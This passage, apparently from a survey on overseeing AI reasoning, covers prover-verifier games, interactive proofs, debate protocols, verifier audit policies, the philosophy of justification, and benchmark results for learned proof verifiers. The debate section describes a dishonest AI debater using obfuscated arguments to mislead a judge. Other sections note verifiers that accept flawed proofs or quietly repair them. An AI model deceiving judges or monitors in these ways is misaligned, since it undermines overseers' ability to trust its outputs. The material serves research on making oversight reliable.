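In later work, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the legibility tax by training one model, the solver, only to get right answers. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. On grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the pair's own version of the ordinary game. Kim and Lee caution that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of that gap. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

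A translation counts as faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the original, even by a different argument. Someone who checks the translation therefore learns whether it supports the answer, but not whether the solver's own reasoning was sound. The same is true of proofs that change when they are translated into Lean.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the games to more protocols with learned verifiers, and tests them on a toy graph problem and on checking computer code. The protocols differ in who may ask what, but they still rely on a network to decide which replies are convincing.

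### Models that prove their answers to an algorithm

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, replace the learned verifier with an algorithm that people write in advance. The model gives an answer y to a question x, and then answers the algorithm's queries about it. The algorithm is *sound* if, for every question x, every wrong answer y and every possible prover,

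Pr[the algorithm accepts y] ≤ s,

where s is a small number that people have proved from the algorithm's specification. The probability comes from random choices during the exchange.

One of their experiments concerns the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a model outputs 6 for 84 and 30. It can prove this by supplying the numbers −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The algorithm checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left side, which equals 6, so none can be larger than 6. If the model had output 3, it would have needed integers a and b with 84a + 30b = 3, but none exist because the left side is always a multiple of 6. No wrong answer can pass, so s is 0 for this task.

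Unlike a track record, this guarantee applies to each question separately, so the user doesn't have to decide which tested problems a new one resembles. The model's ability to prove its right answers is measured only as an average over some set of questions, and it may drop on unfamiliar ones. If it does, the algorithm rejects more answers instead of accepting wrong ones.

Repetition also works better than it does with a learned verifier. If s is 1%, the chance that five runs with fresh random choices all accept a given wrong answer is one in ten billion. The runs are independent because the algorithm makes its own random choices, so a clever prover can't remove that independence. Nothing similar guarantees that 64 analyses by one network will fail independently.

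Amit and colleagues have therefore removed unexplained judgment from the decision to accept an answer. But someone first has to define a correct answer precisely, write an algorithm that checks it, and prove that the algorithm is sound. Interactive proofs exist for a very broad class of mathematical problems, though nobody knows how to specify one that checks whether a penalty in a lease is disproportionate. In effect, this approach meets the demand for explicit rules, and the opaque network only has to find proofs that satisfy them.

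### Random checks by a fallible person

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this idea to a person who has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes. A language model makes a claim, such as that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the person repeatedly picks something to check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once the passed checks provide enough evidence.

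Suppose a person does a check properly with probability c, and a properly done check exposes a false claim with probability d. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − cd, and n checks with probability at most (1 − cd)ⁿ. For example, someone can test a claimed product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. If they do each check correctly 95% of the time, five checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 4%.

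If a schedule has to meet 20 requirements and violates only one, a random check finds the violation with probability d = 1/20. Getting the risk of missing it below 5% would take 59 random checks, while checking each of the 20 requirements once would be certain to find it. Random checking saves effort only when a false claim is likely to fail many of the possible checks. An invalid proof can contain a single bad line, so sampling lines at random is a poor way to check it.

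A learned verifier could do the checking instead, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc would allow this only if its chance of passing a false claim is bounded for every strategy the prover might use. An error rate on a test set does not provide that bound. They also ran simulations in which a second language model challenged the first one's answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. Answers left unrevised after the challenge were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

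### Debate over a single step

A judge can let an opponent find the weak step instead of picking steps at random. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. In a debate over the proof that 1 = 2, one model defends the proof and the other objects to line 5. The judge only has to decide whether line 5 is valid. If a disputed claim is too large to judge, its defender breaks it into smaller claims and the opponent attacks one of those. If each round divides a claim into 100 parts, three rounds can narrow a million-step argument to a single step.

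This procedure greatly reduces how much the judge has to read, but the outcome then depends entirely on one small verdict. Formal analyses of debate usually define what is correct by the human's judgments, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out, so they assume away errors on single steps. Real judges do make such errors. In 2020 experiments by William Saunders and colleagues, cited by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

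Experiments with whole debates are more encouraging. Several found that judges were more accurate after hearing two models argue opposite sides than after questioning one model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Kirchner and colleagues note that these studies mostly used questions about a fictional story, with quotations from the text as evidence. Finding the right quotation takes a different skill from finding a subtle flaw in a proof.

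A harder problem arises when neither debater can locate the flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described such *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. Suppose N is the product of two different 300-digit primes, and neither debater can factor it. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime because no number from 2 to √N divides it, and splits this range into a million parts. Exactly one part contains a divisor. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that N is not prime, so it can tell that the argument has a flaw, but not where. If it challenges a part at random, it will almost certainly pick one without a divisor and lose. Here it could show the judge the quick test instead, but other questions may have no such test.

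*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem with a protocol in which a prover breaks a claim into parts and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, the estimator can give every part a probability of 0.999999. The prover can't find the false part either, so it has no estimate it can successfully challenge. Over a million parts, the small doubts add up to enough to reject the claim that N is prime, so the honest side no longer has to find the flaw.

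The same tactic could defeat a valid argument with a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the estimates for its parts. An argument with several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long proof in which every step is essential seems much less likely to be. People who rely on debate must still trust the judge on small questions, and in the prover–estimator version they must also assume that true claims of the relevant kind have stable arguments. If the judge is a learned verifier, its unexplained verdict on one step can decide the whole dispute.

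### Paying for a better check when the cheap one is unsure

Adversaries and debates are meant to make a verdict more trustworthy. Deciding when a verdict is good enough to use takes fewer resources. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider a cheap verifier that scores each response from 0 to 1, and an expensive one, such as a human expert, whose verdicts they treat as correct. Based on the cheap verifier's score, a system can accept the response, reject it or request the expensive check.

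They first assume that the cheap verifier is *calibrated*, which means that among responses with a score of W, a share W is correct. Suppose the expensive check costs 1, accepting a wrong response costs 10 and rejecting a right one costs 2. Accepting then has an expected cost of 10(1 − W), and rejecting has an expected cost of 2W:

| Score W | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Cheapest action |
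|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 1.94 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | Check |
| 0.30 | 7 | 0.6 | 1 | Reject |

The system minimizes its expected loss by accepting when W is above 0.9, rejecting when W is below 0.5, and running the check in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that some policy of this form is always optimal when the verifier is calibrated.

A useful verifier must be calibrated and also *sharp*, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. If 70% of all responses are correct, a verifier that scores every response 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but the system would still have to check everything. If the verifier is sharp but badly calibrated, the system's thresholds can lead it to accept responses it should check. Suppose only 80% of the responses with a score of 0.97 are correct. Accepting one then has an expected loss of 2, twice the loss from checking it.

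Since real verifiers may be miscalibrated, Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that does not assume calibration. It sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected responses to the expensive check anyway. Without these audits, the system would never detect its false acceptances. When the expensive check shows that a response above the acceptance threshold was wrong, the algorithm raises that threshold. If it audits one accepted response in ten, it weights each such error tenfold to account for errors in the responses it did not audit.

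Over a long run, the algorithm keeps the false acceptance and false rejection rates close to limits set by the user, whatever the questions and however poor the cheap verifier. With 10,000 wrong responses and audits of one decision in ten, however, the formula allows an excess of about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a 5% limit on false acceptance guarantees only that the rate will be no more than about 15%. With a million wrong responses, the allowed excess shrinks to about one point.

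In practice, the error rates settled near their targets. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every move with the strong verifier, which takes more resources to run, solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. One setting of the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, while the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. The savings were smaller on the hardest competition math problems, where the weak verifier's scores were less decisive. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy on these problems with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything with the strong verifier reached 63.5% with 2.8.

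The audits replace trust in the learned verifier's scores with trust in the expert's checks. This helps oversight because an overseer can measure how often the verifier fails without knowing its criterion. But the limits on its errors apply only to the average over all responses. If 4% of the wrong responses are geometry proofs, the verifier could accept all of them and still meet a 5% limit on false acceptances, as long as it accepted almost no other wrong responses. The average also gives a disastrous error the same weight as a trivial one. An overseer can send every high-stakes chain to the expert regardless of its score, but then the verifier saves the expert no work on the chains where mistakes would do the most harm.

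## Whether every justification must rest on a rule

A debate ends with a judge's verdict on a single step, and a random audit ends with an expert's verdict on a response. Neither procedure checks that final verdict. People who want explicit rules object when the final check is a learned verifier, because nobody can state its rule. Defenders of the verifier can reply that rules need justification too, and that every reasoner at some point takes a step without first justifying it.

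### Carroll's regress

The classic argument for this reply comes from Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, was also a logician. In his dialogue, Achilles tries to make a Tortoise accept a conclusion from Euclid's geometry, Z, which is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal. The Tortoise already accepts premises 1 and 2:

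1. Things that equal the same thing equal each other.
2. These two sides equal the same thing.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, Z is true.
4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, Z is true.
5. If 1, 2, 3 and 4 are true, Z is true.

The Tortoise accepts premises 1 and 2 but doesn't see why they commit it to the conclusion Z, so Achilles asks it to accept 3, which says that if 1 and 2 are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts 3, and Achilles tells it that Z now follows. The Tortoise treats this as a new claim and asks him to write it in the notebook as 4. It accepts 4 and then asks for 5. Months later Achilles is still writing, and by the Tortoise's count the list has passed a thousand steps.

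Adding another premise never helps because the Tortoise already has enough information. It still has to infer Z from the premises, however many there are. Bertrand Russell distinguished implication from inference in 1903. An implication, "if p, then q", is a statement that someone can believe without believing p. An inference, "p, therefore q", is something a person does. Premise 3 is an implication, and the Tortoise has yet to make the inference.

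Formal systems keep axioms separate from rules of inference. Hilbert's definition of a proof, for instance, has a separate clause that lets B follow from A and "A implies B", a rule called *modus ponens*. Without that clause, the system could prove only its axioms, even if someone added a thousand more about what implies what.

Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody replied to the piece in Carroll's lifetime, though it is now a classic in the philosophy of logic. Philosophers usually take it to show that anyone who refused to make an inference before accepting a premise that permits it would never make one, and few conclude that logic is unjustified.

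### Where reasons stop

Carroll's puzzle is a special case of an older problem. Suppose someone rejects line 5 of the proof that 1 = 2 because it divides by zero, and a critic asks why that is wrong. The person can answer that zero times any number is zero, so no number could be the result. If the critic keeps asking, the person will reach the axioms of arithmetic and the rules of logic. From there, they can keep giving new reasons forever, repeat an earlier reason, or stop at something they can't argue for. Philosophers call this choice the *Münchhausen trilemma*, after the baron who claimed he pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

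Nobody can complete an endless series of reasons, and a circle of reasons can support almost any claim. Most replies therefore include some stopping point, and their defenders have to explain why it isn't arbitrary.

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), found a similar regress in the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule first. People can consult rules badly, for instance by picking one that doesn't apply. If consulting a rule well required consulting another rule first, nobody could begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something takes more than knowing that certain statements are true. A mathematician who looks at line 5 and recognizes a − b as the factor that must not be zero is using a skill of this kind. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, goes further and denies that reasoning is essentially rule-following.

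Ryle's argument makes it plausible that a network could be skilled at judging proofs even if nobody can write down what it does. But people still need some reason to believe that the network has this skill.

### What a written rule leaves open

Stating a rule doesn't settle how to apply it. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is continuing in the same way. A teacher can explain the rule again in other words, but the pupil could misunderstand those words too.

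Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function, "quus", which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" they always meant quus, which fits all their past sums equally well, so the answer should be 5. They might reply that they were following a rule about counting two heaps together, but the skeptic can give "counting" a deviant meaning too. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about the person alone answers the skeptic, and we call an answer correct because it agrees with what the rest of the community would say. Many philosophers reject this conclusion but have found it hard to say exactly which fact Kripke missed.

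Kripke's skeptical doubt is less of a threat to explicit rules than it may seem, because different people or programs applying an explicit rule only have to reach the same verdict, and we can observe whether they do. The doubt applies both to Lean's separate kernels and to graders using DeepSeek's rubric, but only the graders pose a practical problem, because they can disagree while the kernels agree even on enormous proofs.

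### Blind reasoning

If some steps need no prior justification, it would be good to know which ones. Paul Boghossian proposed an answer in his half of the two-part paper *Blind Reasoning* (Boghossian and Williamson, 2003). In his example, he believes that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He checks the calendar, sees that it is the 20th, and concludes that she is playing. This is modus ponens, and he is clearly justified in his conclusion, but it is difficult to say why.

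One answer is that the inference is valid, meaning it can't lead from truths to a falsehood. Boghossian objects that validity is not enough. Someone who knows that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers, with n greater than 2, could infer in one step that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. This inference is valid because Fermat's Last Theorem is true. But a person who made it without having heard of any proof would not be justified. The same objection applies to reliabilism, since this person's inference would always be right.

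Another answer is that the reasoner must be able to tell, by reflection, that the premises support the conclusion. Boghossian argues that this leads back to the Tortoise's problem. Suppose the reasoner knows that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this knowledge to his inference about Argerich, he has to reason that if an inference has this form, it is valid; that his inference has this form; and that it is therefore valid. This is modus ponens again, so he must already be justified in using the rule before he can become justified in using it.

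Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be "blind but blameless". People may rely on them without being able to justify the rule, because nobody could have the concepts involved without being willing to reason this way. For example, someone who was never willing to infer q from p and "if p, then q" would not understand "if". So we can't blame people for making such an inference without a prior reason to trust it.

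A problem with this idea is that people can invent concepts with bad inferences built in. Arthur Prior's word "tonk" comes with two rules. One may infer "A tonk B" from any statement A, and one may infer B from "A tonk B". Together they allow anyone to infer anything. Boghossian's word "flurg" is a subtler example. Its rules say that every elliptic curve is flurg and that everything flurg corresponds to a modular form. Together they imply that every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, which is a deep and true result, part of which Andrew Wiles had to prove to establish Fermat's Last Theorem. But making up a word doesn't justify anyone in believing that result.

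Boghossian replies that nobody could really follow the rules for "tonk", and that "flurg" is a defective concept. A careful person would define "flurg" conditionally, leaving open whether it names anything: if there is a property that every elliptic curve has and that guarantees a modular form, then "flurg" names that property. Nobody can define "if" this way, because the definition would have to begin with "if", so the objection does not apply to basic logical words.

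Williamson challenges the premise that having a concept requires accepting particular inferences. For example, in 1985 the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens, and it is hard to believe that he did not understand the word "if". Schechter and Enoch argue in *Meaning and Justification* that facts about meaning can't be the fundamental reason we are justified in using modus ponens.

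Demont (2008), in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, raises an objection that bears more directly on oversight. He argues that being justified in making an inference is worthless unless one can also be justified in claiming that it is valid. That seems too strong for everyday thought, since children reason well without any views about validity. But overseers have to defend their verdicts to people who doubt them, and saying that a judgment was blind but blameless is not an adequate defense.

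### Methods that people can't do without

Enoch and Schechter (2008), in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, try to end the chain of justification with what people need to do rather than with what words mean. They start from a parable by Hans Reichenbach. A blind man lost in the mountains feels his way along a path with his stick. He has no evidence that the path leads to safety, and it may lead over a cliff. But if following the path doesn't work, nothing will, so he is right to follow it.

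In their account, a person is justified in using a method as *basic*, meaning that no other method supports it, if there is some project that reason requires of them and two conditions hold:

1. The person can succeed in the project by using the method.
2. The person can't succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

Planning for the future is such a project. Modus ponens passes because a plan to take an umbrella if it rains is useless to someone who sees the rain and can't draw the conclusion. Affirming the consequent, which infers p from "if p, then q" and q, does not pass because no required project depends on it. Inference to the best explanation passes because people could not make sense of the world if it never worked. Enoch and Schechter contrast it with inference to the third-worst explanation, which nobody could use to explain anything.

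An obvious objection is that a method we can't do without may still give false results. The blind man has good reason to follow the path but no reason to believe that it leads to safety. Enoch and Schechter reply that reason doesn't require survival, as it does explaining the world, and that the man can survive without believing the path is safe. This doesn't fully answer the objection, though their first condition provides some link to truth, since nobody succeeds at explaining the world with explanations that are badly wrong. They also concede that someone whom a demon systematically deceives may be unjustified in using a method that we are justified in using, even if everything seems the same to both of us.

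Crispin Wright thinks people are entitled by default to assume that sources such as perception are reliable, because inquiry would be impossible if they first had to gather evidence for this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Duncan Pritchard objects that this argument shows only that the assumption is practical.

A learned verifier doesn't qualify as a stopping point on any of these accounts. People can understand what a proof is without accepting any network's verdicts, and they can conduct inquiry without a network. Enoch and Schechter's test covers only methods that people use as basic, and overseers adopt a verifier because they have reasoned that it will work. The test therefore doesn't cover verifiers, even if overseeing AI systems is a required project and no other method can keep up with the volume of reasoning. A verifier is like a thermometer,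 Enoch and Schechter's own example of a method that needs prior support, which someone may rely on because they are already justified in believing that it is accurate.

### A verifier of the verifier

A third network could check DeepSeek's meta-verifier, but it would raise the same question as the first two. At some point the chain has to stop at something that no further check supports, whether a person, a formal proof checker or a network. This suggests a tempting argument:

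1. Every chain of checks ends in something that people accept without a further check.
2. A formal proof ends in the rules of a kernel, and people accept those rules without proof.
3. So the lack of a further check is not enough to disqualify a stopping point.
4. So a learned verifier is as good a stopping point as a kernel.

Line 3 is right, at least for anyone who accepts formal proofs. But line 4 doesn't follow, because stopping points can differ in other ways. If it did follow, reading tea leaves would be as good as either. Enoch and Schechter similarly say it is highly implausible that the difference between good and bad basic methods is a brute fact.

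People do accept a kernel's rules without proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, can't prove its own consistency. Such a proof would give little reason to trust the system anyway, because an inconsistent system of ordinary logic proves every statement, including its own consistency.

People can't prove the rules from nothing, but they can examine them. A logician can look for cases where a rule leads from truths to a falsehood. A programmer can write a second kernel from the same rules, and if the two kernels disagree about a proof, people can use the rules to determine which one has the bug. Anyone can also try to get a kernel to accept a false theorem. If they succeed, developers can trace the failure to a particular rule or piece of code and correct it.

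None of this works as well for a network with billions of weights. Researchers can study parts of its computation, but nobody can read the weights and work out which proofs it will accept. A copy of the network on another computer will make the same mistakes. A second network trained on the same labels may make different ones, but when the two disagree, there is no specification to consult, so someone has to study the proof. People can attack a learned verifier as easily as a kernel, and probably more successfully, but a successful attack shows only that the verifier accepts one bad proof. Developers can add that proof to the training data, but retraining may change the verdicts on other proofs in ways nobody predicted.

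The contrast between the kernel and the learned verifier isn't absolute. Few of a kernel's users have examined the compiler and processor it runs on, and a reliabilist can treat inspection as one more kind of evidence of reliability. That seems right, and it also shows that justification doesn't end with either the kernel or the verifier. Trust in both rests on perception, memory and ordinary reasoning, which everyone has to use. The verifier is connected to these almost entirely through its test results, so the source of the correct verdicts in the test matters a great deal.

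### A verifier that grades its own test

Expert verdicts are expensive and a verifier's cost almost nothing, but using the verifier's own verdicts to test it leads to what philosophers call the *problem of easy knowledge*. In an example by Jonathan Vogel (2000), Roxanne has a car with an accurate fuel gauge, but she has never found out whether it is accurate. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and, trusting it, believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right. After doing this on many days, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

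Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a version in which someone tests their color vision by looking at colored cards and judging that each card has the color it appears to have. The same reasoning for a verifier would go like this:

1. The verifier accepts proof 1.
2. So proof 1 is valid.
3. So the verifier was right about proof 1.
4. By the same reasoning, it was right about proofs 2 to 200.
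5. So it made no mistakes in 200 verdicts.
6. So it is reliable.

Suppose the 200 proofs are in fact half valid and half flawed, and the verifier's verdicts are as follows:

| | Valid proofs | Flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 90 | 30 |
| Verifier rejects | 10 | 70 |

The verifier agrees with expert labels on 80% of the proofs and accepts 30% of the flawed ones. If its own verdicts serve as the labels instead, all 120 accepted proofs count as valid and all 80 rejected ones count as flawed, so its measured accuracy is 100% and its false acceptance rate is zero. A verifier that accepted everything would also score 100%, and so would one that got every proof wrong. Because every verifier gets a perfect score on this test, the score is no evidence of whether a verifier is good or bad. Thomas Reid compared this sort of test to asking a man whether he is honest.

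Running the verifier twice on each proof is a little better, because if it accepts a proof once and rejects it once, one of the verdicts must be wrong. But this detects only errors the verifier doesn't make consistently. Suppose two verifiers are each right 80% of the time. One makes errors at random, so its two verdicts on a proof agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The other always misjudges the same fifth of the proofs, so its verdicts always agree. It looks perfect on this test, though it is no more accurate than the first. Cohen makes the same point about color vision. If colors seemed to keep changing, that would be a warning sign, but someone to whom red things always look green would not notice anything wrong.

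Almost everyone agrees that this reasoning is bad, but philosophers disagree about which step fails. If the verifier is in fact reliable, simple reliabilism counts the belief in line 2 as justified, and the later lines follow by ordinary logic and induction. Vogel took this as a reason to reject reliabilism. He later proposed that nobody can use a rule to justify believing that the rule is reliable. Cohen replies that this ban, as Vogel words it, already rules out line 2, so accepting it means giving up the theory it was meant to save. Jonathan Weisberg would instead forbid conclusions that the original evidence does not support by itself. Cohen objects that someone could then know that a card looks red and is red without being allowed to conclude that its apparent color matches its real one.

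A simpler remedy is to hold that a source can give people knowledge only if they know it is reliable, a principle Cohen discussed in 2002. A stronger version requires them to know this first, which blocks line 2 for anyone without independent evidence about the verifier. Applied to perception, the stronger version threatens to make all knowledge of the world impossible, because people can't find out whether their senses are reliable without using them.

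Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, accepts some circularity for this reason. In his example, someone lists many perceptual beliefs, notes that nearly all of them were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. The conclusion isn't among the premises, but we can establish the premises only by trusting perception. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity* and argues that it need not prevent the argument from justifying its conclusion. If perception justifies beliefs without people first having to show that it is reliable, then the premises are justified and can support the conclusion. But the argument can't convince someone who really doubts perception. Nor can anyone reach what he calls "full reflective assurance", in which they have defended every premise they use, because they eventually have to assume what they are trying to prove.

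Alston's defense does little to justify letting a verifier certify itself. As he pointed out in later work, a crystal-ball gazer could also say that if the ball is reliable, its own record can show this. His argument is also about basic sources, meaning those that every good argument for their reliability has to use. A learned verifier isn't basic in this sense, at least for proofs that a person can read or Lean can check. Overseers can therefore insist on independent evidence before they trust a verifier, without becoming skeptics about everything.

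People who start with a proper test can make a subtler version of the mistake. Weisberg imagines Starla, who knows that a newspaper is reliable. She believes a sentence in it, counts this as another success for the paper, and becomes slightly more confident in the next sentence. Cohen agrees with Weisberg that she is not entitled to even this slight gain, because her confidence in the sentence already matched the paper's reliability. Similarly, suppose experts find that a verifier is right 95% of the time, and it then judges another 10,000 proofs that nobody checks. Those verdicts add nothing to its track record, so the best estimate of its accuracy is still 95%, which would mean about 500 mistakes.

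A few independent checks can reveal errors that the verifier's own verdicts can't, however many of them there are. In the example with 200 proofs, the verifier accepted 120, of which 30 were flawed. If an expert who reliably spots flaws reads a random 20 of the accepted proofs, the chance that all 20 are valid is only about 0.2%.

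## How accurate learned verifiers are when tested

To test a verifier, researchers need reasoning chains whose validity they have established independently of it, usually by paying experts to read them. In some tests, the verifier has to find the first wrong step in a chain. In others, researchers compare its grade for a whole proof with an expert's. Researchers also plant errors in correct proofs, or ask a model to prove something false and see whether it claims to have succeeded.

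### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench and PRMBench were among the earliest tests of how well verifiers find errors in reasoning. For ProcessBench, experts read solutions by 12 models and marked the first error in each. For PRMBench, a model planted errors of chosen types in solutions, and people checked that each error fit its type. Most solutions in both are elementary by current standards.

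Dedicated process reward models now score in the mid-70s on both tests. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench for a model that reads the later steps of a chain before judging an earlier one. General-purpose models do somewhat better on ProcessBench. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 84.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.1 for GPT-5.5, both with extended reasoning switched on. Both scores are below the 87.9 mentioned earlier for o1-mini, a much weaker model from 2024. This is probably because prompts and disputed labels now affect scores as much as ability does, rather than because verifiers have become worse. ProcessBench is therefore little help in judging which strong verifier is better.

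Scores are much lower outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues built a test from 3,595 reasoning chains in science and logic. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 64.4 on it, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.9, and the best process reward model averaged 37.4. Gemini's lowest score, 50.1, was on deductive logic, even though explicit rules exist for it. The deductive chains were also the longest, averaging 21 steps, so the first error could be at more steps.

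General models tend to flag errors too early, while process reward models tend to flag them too late or miss them. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 located the first error in 40% of the flawed chains. In another 42% it flagged an earlier step that the annotators considered sound, and in 18% it flagged a later step or none. The best process reward model flagged too early in 17% of the flawed chains and too late or not at all in 57%. The F1 score weights both mistakes equally, but flagging too early is less harmful if an overseer only wants to reject flawed chains, because the overseer still rejects the chain.

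### Grading whole proofs

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three collections of olympiad-level proofs that AI models had written and experts had graded. Each verifier saw only the problem and the proof, and had to call the proof correct or incorrect. The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of valid proofs that a verifier passes and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. A verifier that rejects everything gets 50%, however many of the proofs are flawed.

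Balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were less accurate than the larger ones mainly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average. They rejected valid proofs only 1.1 points more often.

The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step evaluation lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, mainly because it led the model to reject valid proofs. Verdicts also varied between runs with the same prompt, which would not happen with an explicit rule. With its best prompt, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times in a row on only 76.8% of the proofs in one collection.

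Naik and colleagues read the false acceptances and found two common patterns. Sometimes the verifier repeated the faulty inference in its own analysis and approved it, and sometimes it repaired the proof without mentioning the repair. For example, if a proof claims something for every whole number n but covers only even n, a strong mathematical model can easily work out the odd case itself and may then report that the incomplete proof is correct. The models that translate student proofs into Lean made a similar mistake when they corrected a student's slip so that the code would compile.

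Naik and colleagues used this habit in a prompt that asks the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any repair. They had an AI agent search for more such prompts, each aimed at a different weakness, such as false lemmas or conclusions that don't follow. Together, 12 prompts led a mid-sized open model to find all but three of the known errors in 140 flawed proofs. The strictest prompt found only 108 by itself. So the model had the mathematical ability to find nearly all of the errors, but no single prompt got it to do so. Some of the prompts also made the model reject more than a third of valid proofs, so an overseer could not reject every proof that any of them flagged.

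### Planted errors and human graders

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error was meant to lower the score by a certain number of points out of 7, and two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions. The researchers measured agreement by *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights a disagreement of d points by d²/49, so confusing a 7 with a 0 counts 49 times as much as confusing a 7 with a 6.

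Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, and none agreed with expert grades as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.76). In their main comparison of 14 models, every model's agreement was below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53, which is the more relevant figure for oversight because nobody has a marking scheme for new reasoning.

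Most of the models whose average error the researchers compared in detail graded too generously. Even with the marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. But the test was small, with 48 solutions to six problems, and planted errors may be unusually hard to notice because the text around them is an expert's correct solution. The models Naik and colleagues tested did better on errors that generators had made on their own.

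The two experts also disagreed with each other. They gave exactly the same grade to 58% of the solutions and came within one point on 85%. Agreement is higher when graders only pass or fail a proof, and Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90.4% for that task. This raw agreement isn't directly comparable to the 87.7% balanced accuracy, but the figures suggest that good verifiers come close to human graders at passing or failing olympiad proofs and are clearly behind at judging how much an error matters.

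Disagreement among graders also affects which cases end up in a test. In their test of science and logic, Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the original chains, including those on which no two annotators agreed. All three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the rest. The remaining chains are probably easier to judge than the ones an overseer would meet, because nobody removes the disputed cases in practice.

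### When the label is wrong

A verifier can also be marked wrong for catching an error that human graders missed. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined proofs that had received full marks from human graders but that a verifier had rejected. Of the 20 GPT-5 objections examined, nine identified critical errors, nine identified minor errors, and two were unfounded. Eight of ten objections by Gemini 3 Pro identified critical errors, but 18 of 20 by a small Qwen model were unfounded.

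Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two verifiers. Suppose graders passed 100 proofs, but 10 of them contain serious errors the graders missed. A perfect verifier rejects those 10, so its measured false rejection rate is 10%. A lenient verifier that misses the same errors has a measured rate of zero. As verifiers get stronger, a larger share of their apparent mistakes will be the graders' mistakes.

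Huang and colleagues could see the verifier's objection as they read, which makes an error much easier to spot. They looked less closely at proofs that both the graders and the verifier had passed. If some of those proofs are flawed, the test counts them as correct acceptances, and the verifier looks more accurate than it is. The corrections therefore give a better estimate of false rejections but leave false acceptances, the more dangerous error, largely unexamined.

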